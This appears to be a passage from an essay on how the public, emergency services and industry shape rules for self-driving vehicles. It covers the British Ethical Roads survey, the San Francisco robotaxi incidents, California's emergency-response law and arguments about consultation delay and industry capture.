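The British project Ethical Roads tried to find out what ordinary people want self-driving software to do. *Self-driving but guided by people* (Reed, Houghton and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people and two workshops on how a self-driving city bus service should behave. The researchers wanted the results to inform an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of the behaviour society expects, that would have some democratic legitimacy.

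Of eight values, safety, legality and trust seemed to matter most to participants and cost least. The researchers also found broad support for "red lines" requiring self-driving vehicles to make roads safer, follow a clear legal framework, protect all road users equally, and never take risks to save time or money. Participants accepted sharing data with insurers and the police if privacy rules allowed it.

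These results are hard to turn into software. Driving faster almost always trades some safety for time, so a bus that took no risks to save time could not run at all. Protecting everyone equally could mean either counting everyone's harm equally or evening out their risks, and the two led to different paths in the narrow-street example.

Workshop participants wanted the vehicles always to obey the rules of the road, but survey respondents would rather a vehicle broke a rule than injured someone. The researchers suggest that people may have understood the scenarios differently. They propose showing participants simulated driving and asking which behaviour they find acceptable, which would give engineers more precise information.

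Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen, who had helped with two large public dialogues, are more critical of such exercises in *Rejecting Acceptance* (2021). They argue that the usual model assumes people will learn about self-driving vehicles, accept them and then adopt them. In their view, organisers treat the public as future customers rather than citizens, and the technology as already defined. They think dialogue can improve policy, but only if policymakers are willing to change their plans.

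British government research partly supports them. The Department for Transport's *Great self-driving exploration* aimed to learn what people wanted from the technology, but also to raise awareness and communicate safety information effectively. The 2026 consultation paper cites research on which safety messages work best, which is more useful for advertising the cars than for regulating them. Reed and colleagues accept that the phrase "public acceptance" misrepresents the issue, yet they hope the vehicles won't be "scuppered by a minority of vocal opponents", a description that would fit some of the people the cars injure.

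*Driverless Futures*, a survey from 2021 and 2022, asked people as citizens how they wanted transport to develop, and found consensus on some questions and wide disagreement on others.

Government workshops may also have had some effect. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, including Nick Reed of Ethical Roads, used six workshops in three places to ask people about the "careful and competent" standard. Participants gave it moderate support but often found it ambiguous. They described good driving by what a driver does rather than by crash statistics, and the draft principles also describe it this way. However, British driving examiners and the Dutch vehicle authority were already taking a similar approach, so the participants may only have confirmed what officials intended to do.

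### Cities and emergency services

Fire crews and city officials deal with self-driving cars in their jobs and record what goes wrong, but their evidence hasn't always swayed regulators. In August 2023 a California commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco, even though city officials had objected and the fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. Soon afterwards a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the state's request.

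In October 2023 a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. The fire department's complaints had not stopped Cruise's expansion, but the state suspended the company's permits within weeks because of the injury and the way Cruise handled it. Cruise reprogrammed its cars to stay still after that kind of collision, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business in 2024.

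California has since given emergency services more power. A 2024 law, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, requires companies to run a dedicated emergency phone line and to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official's message.

Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which San Francisco's mayor backed in July, would set similar rules nationally. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders* (2026), companies would have to provide standard emergency protocols and a 24-hour hotline, and officials could digitally block cars from an emergency zone. The city's fire chief, Dean Crispen, said many of these measures were already in place there. Waymo supports the bill, which would require its competitors to take many of the measures Waymo already takes.

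Morrison has also told companies to stop their cars interfering with first responders and planned to meet them about it. Unlike pedestrians, first responders have official standing and can log every blocked fire engine, and the companies need their cooperation after a crash. The power to clear a street resembles the emergency mechanism that a pedestrian in Brisbane asked about, but only officials can use it.

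### How the routes compare

| Route | Who gets a say | Stage | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Act and consultations | Industry, road users' and road-safety bodies by law; anyone who replies | Before the government authorises any car | The minister must consult, and Parliament must approve; manufacturers must meet the result |
| American rulemaking | Anyone who sends a comment | After a proposal, before the final rule | The agency must answer significant comments; manufacturers must obey the rule |
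| UL 4600 | Nobody directly; the developer analyses risks to road users | Design and operation | The developer, if it adopts the standard |
| IEEE 7000 | Stakeholders whom the developer invites | Early design | The developer, if it adopts the standard |
| ISO 39003 | Nobody directly | Design | Nobody |
| Public dialogues | A sample whom researchers recruit | Usually before or during policymaking | Nobody |
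| Emergency services in California | Emergency officials | During an emergency | The company, within minutes |

Only California's emergency law requires a company to respond directly to an outsider. In the consultations and rulemaking, outsiders address officials, so a pedestrian's argument reaches the designer only if the officials include it in the final text.

### Delay and capture

Companies can object that involving outside parties delays safer cars and lets organised interests shape the rules in their favour. In Britain, Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and the department doesn't expect the full framework until the second half of 2027. But the two consultations on the safety principles lasted only about 12 weeks each. Officials took more than nine months to publish the results of the first, and they are also waiting for the UN regulation.

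Delaying self-driving cars by 24 weeks for consultation could lead to deaths they would have prevented. RoSPA notes that 1,624 people died on British roads in 2023. If self-driving cars took over 1 per cent of driving immediately and halved the deaths on those miles, they would save about eight people a year, so a 24-week delay would mean about four more deaths. The real number is probably much smaller, since no company could expand that quickly and officials can draft other rules while they wait for replies. A consultation could easily save more lives than that if it uncovered one dangerous fault common to a whole fleet.

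The worry about capture is stronger, but the British figures suggest that any capture would be by industry. In 2025, insurers, trade bodies, developers and vehicle operators sent 27 responses, while safety and road-user groups sent 11. The department then sided with industry on the standard. That doesn't prove capture, because there were reasonable arguments for matching the UN regulation. But closing the consultation would make the imbalance worse, since companies would still meet officials about approvals and trials, and most pedestrians would not.

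Governments could reduce the imbalance by paying small organisations for their time, asking specific questions about streets instead of general ones about principles, and approaching people who don't reply. The department has promised a further consultation on the details of authorisation, so disability groups that missed the first one can still ask for tests with wheelchair users and people with guide dogs.
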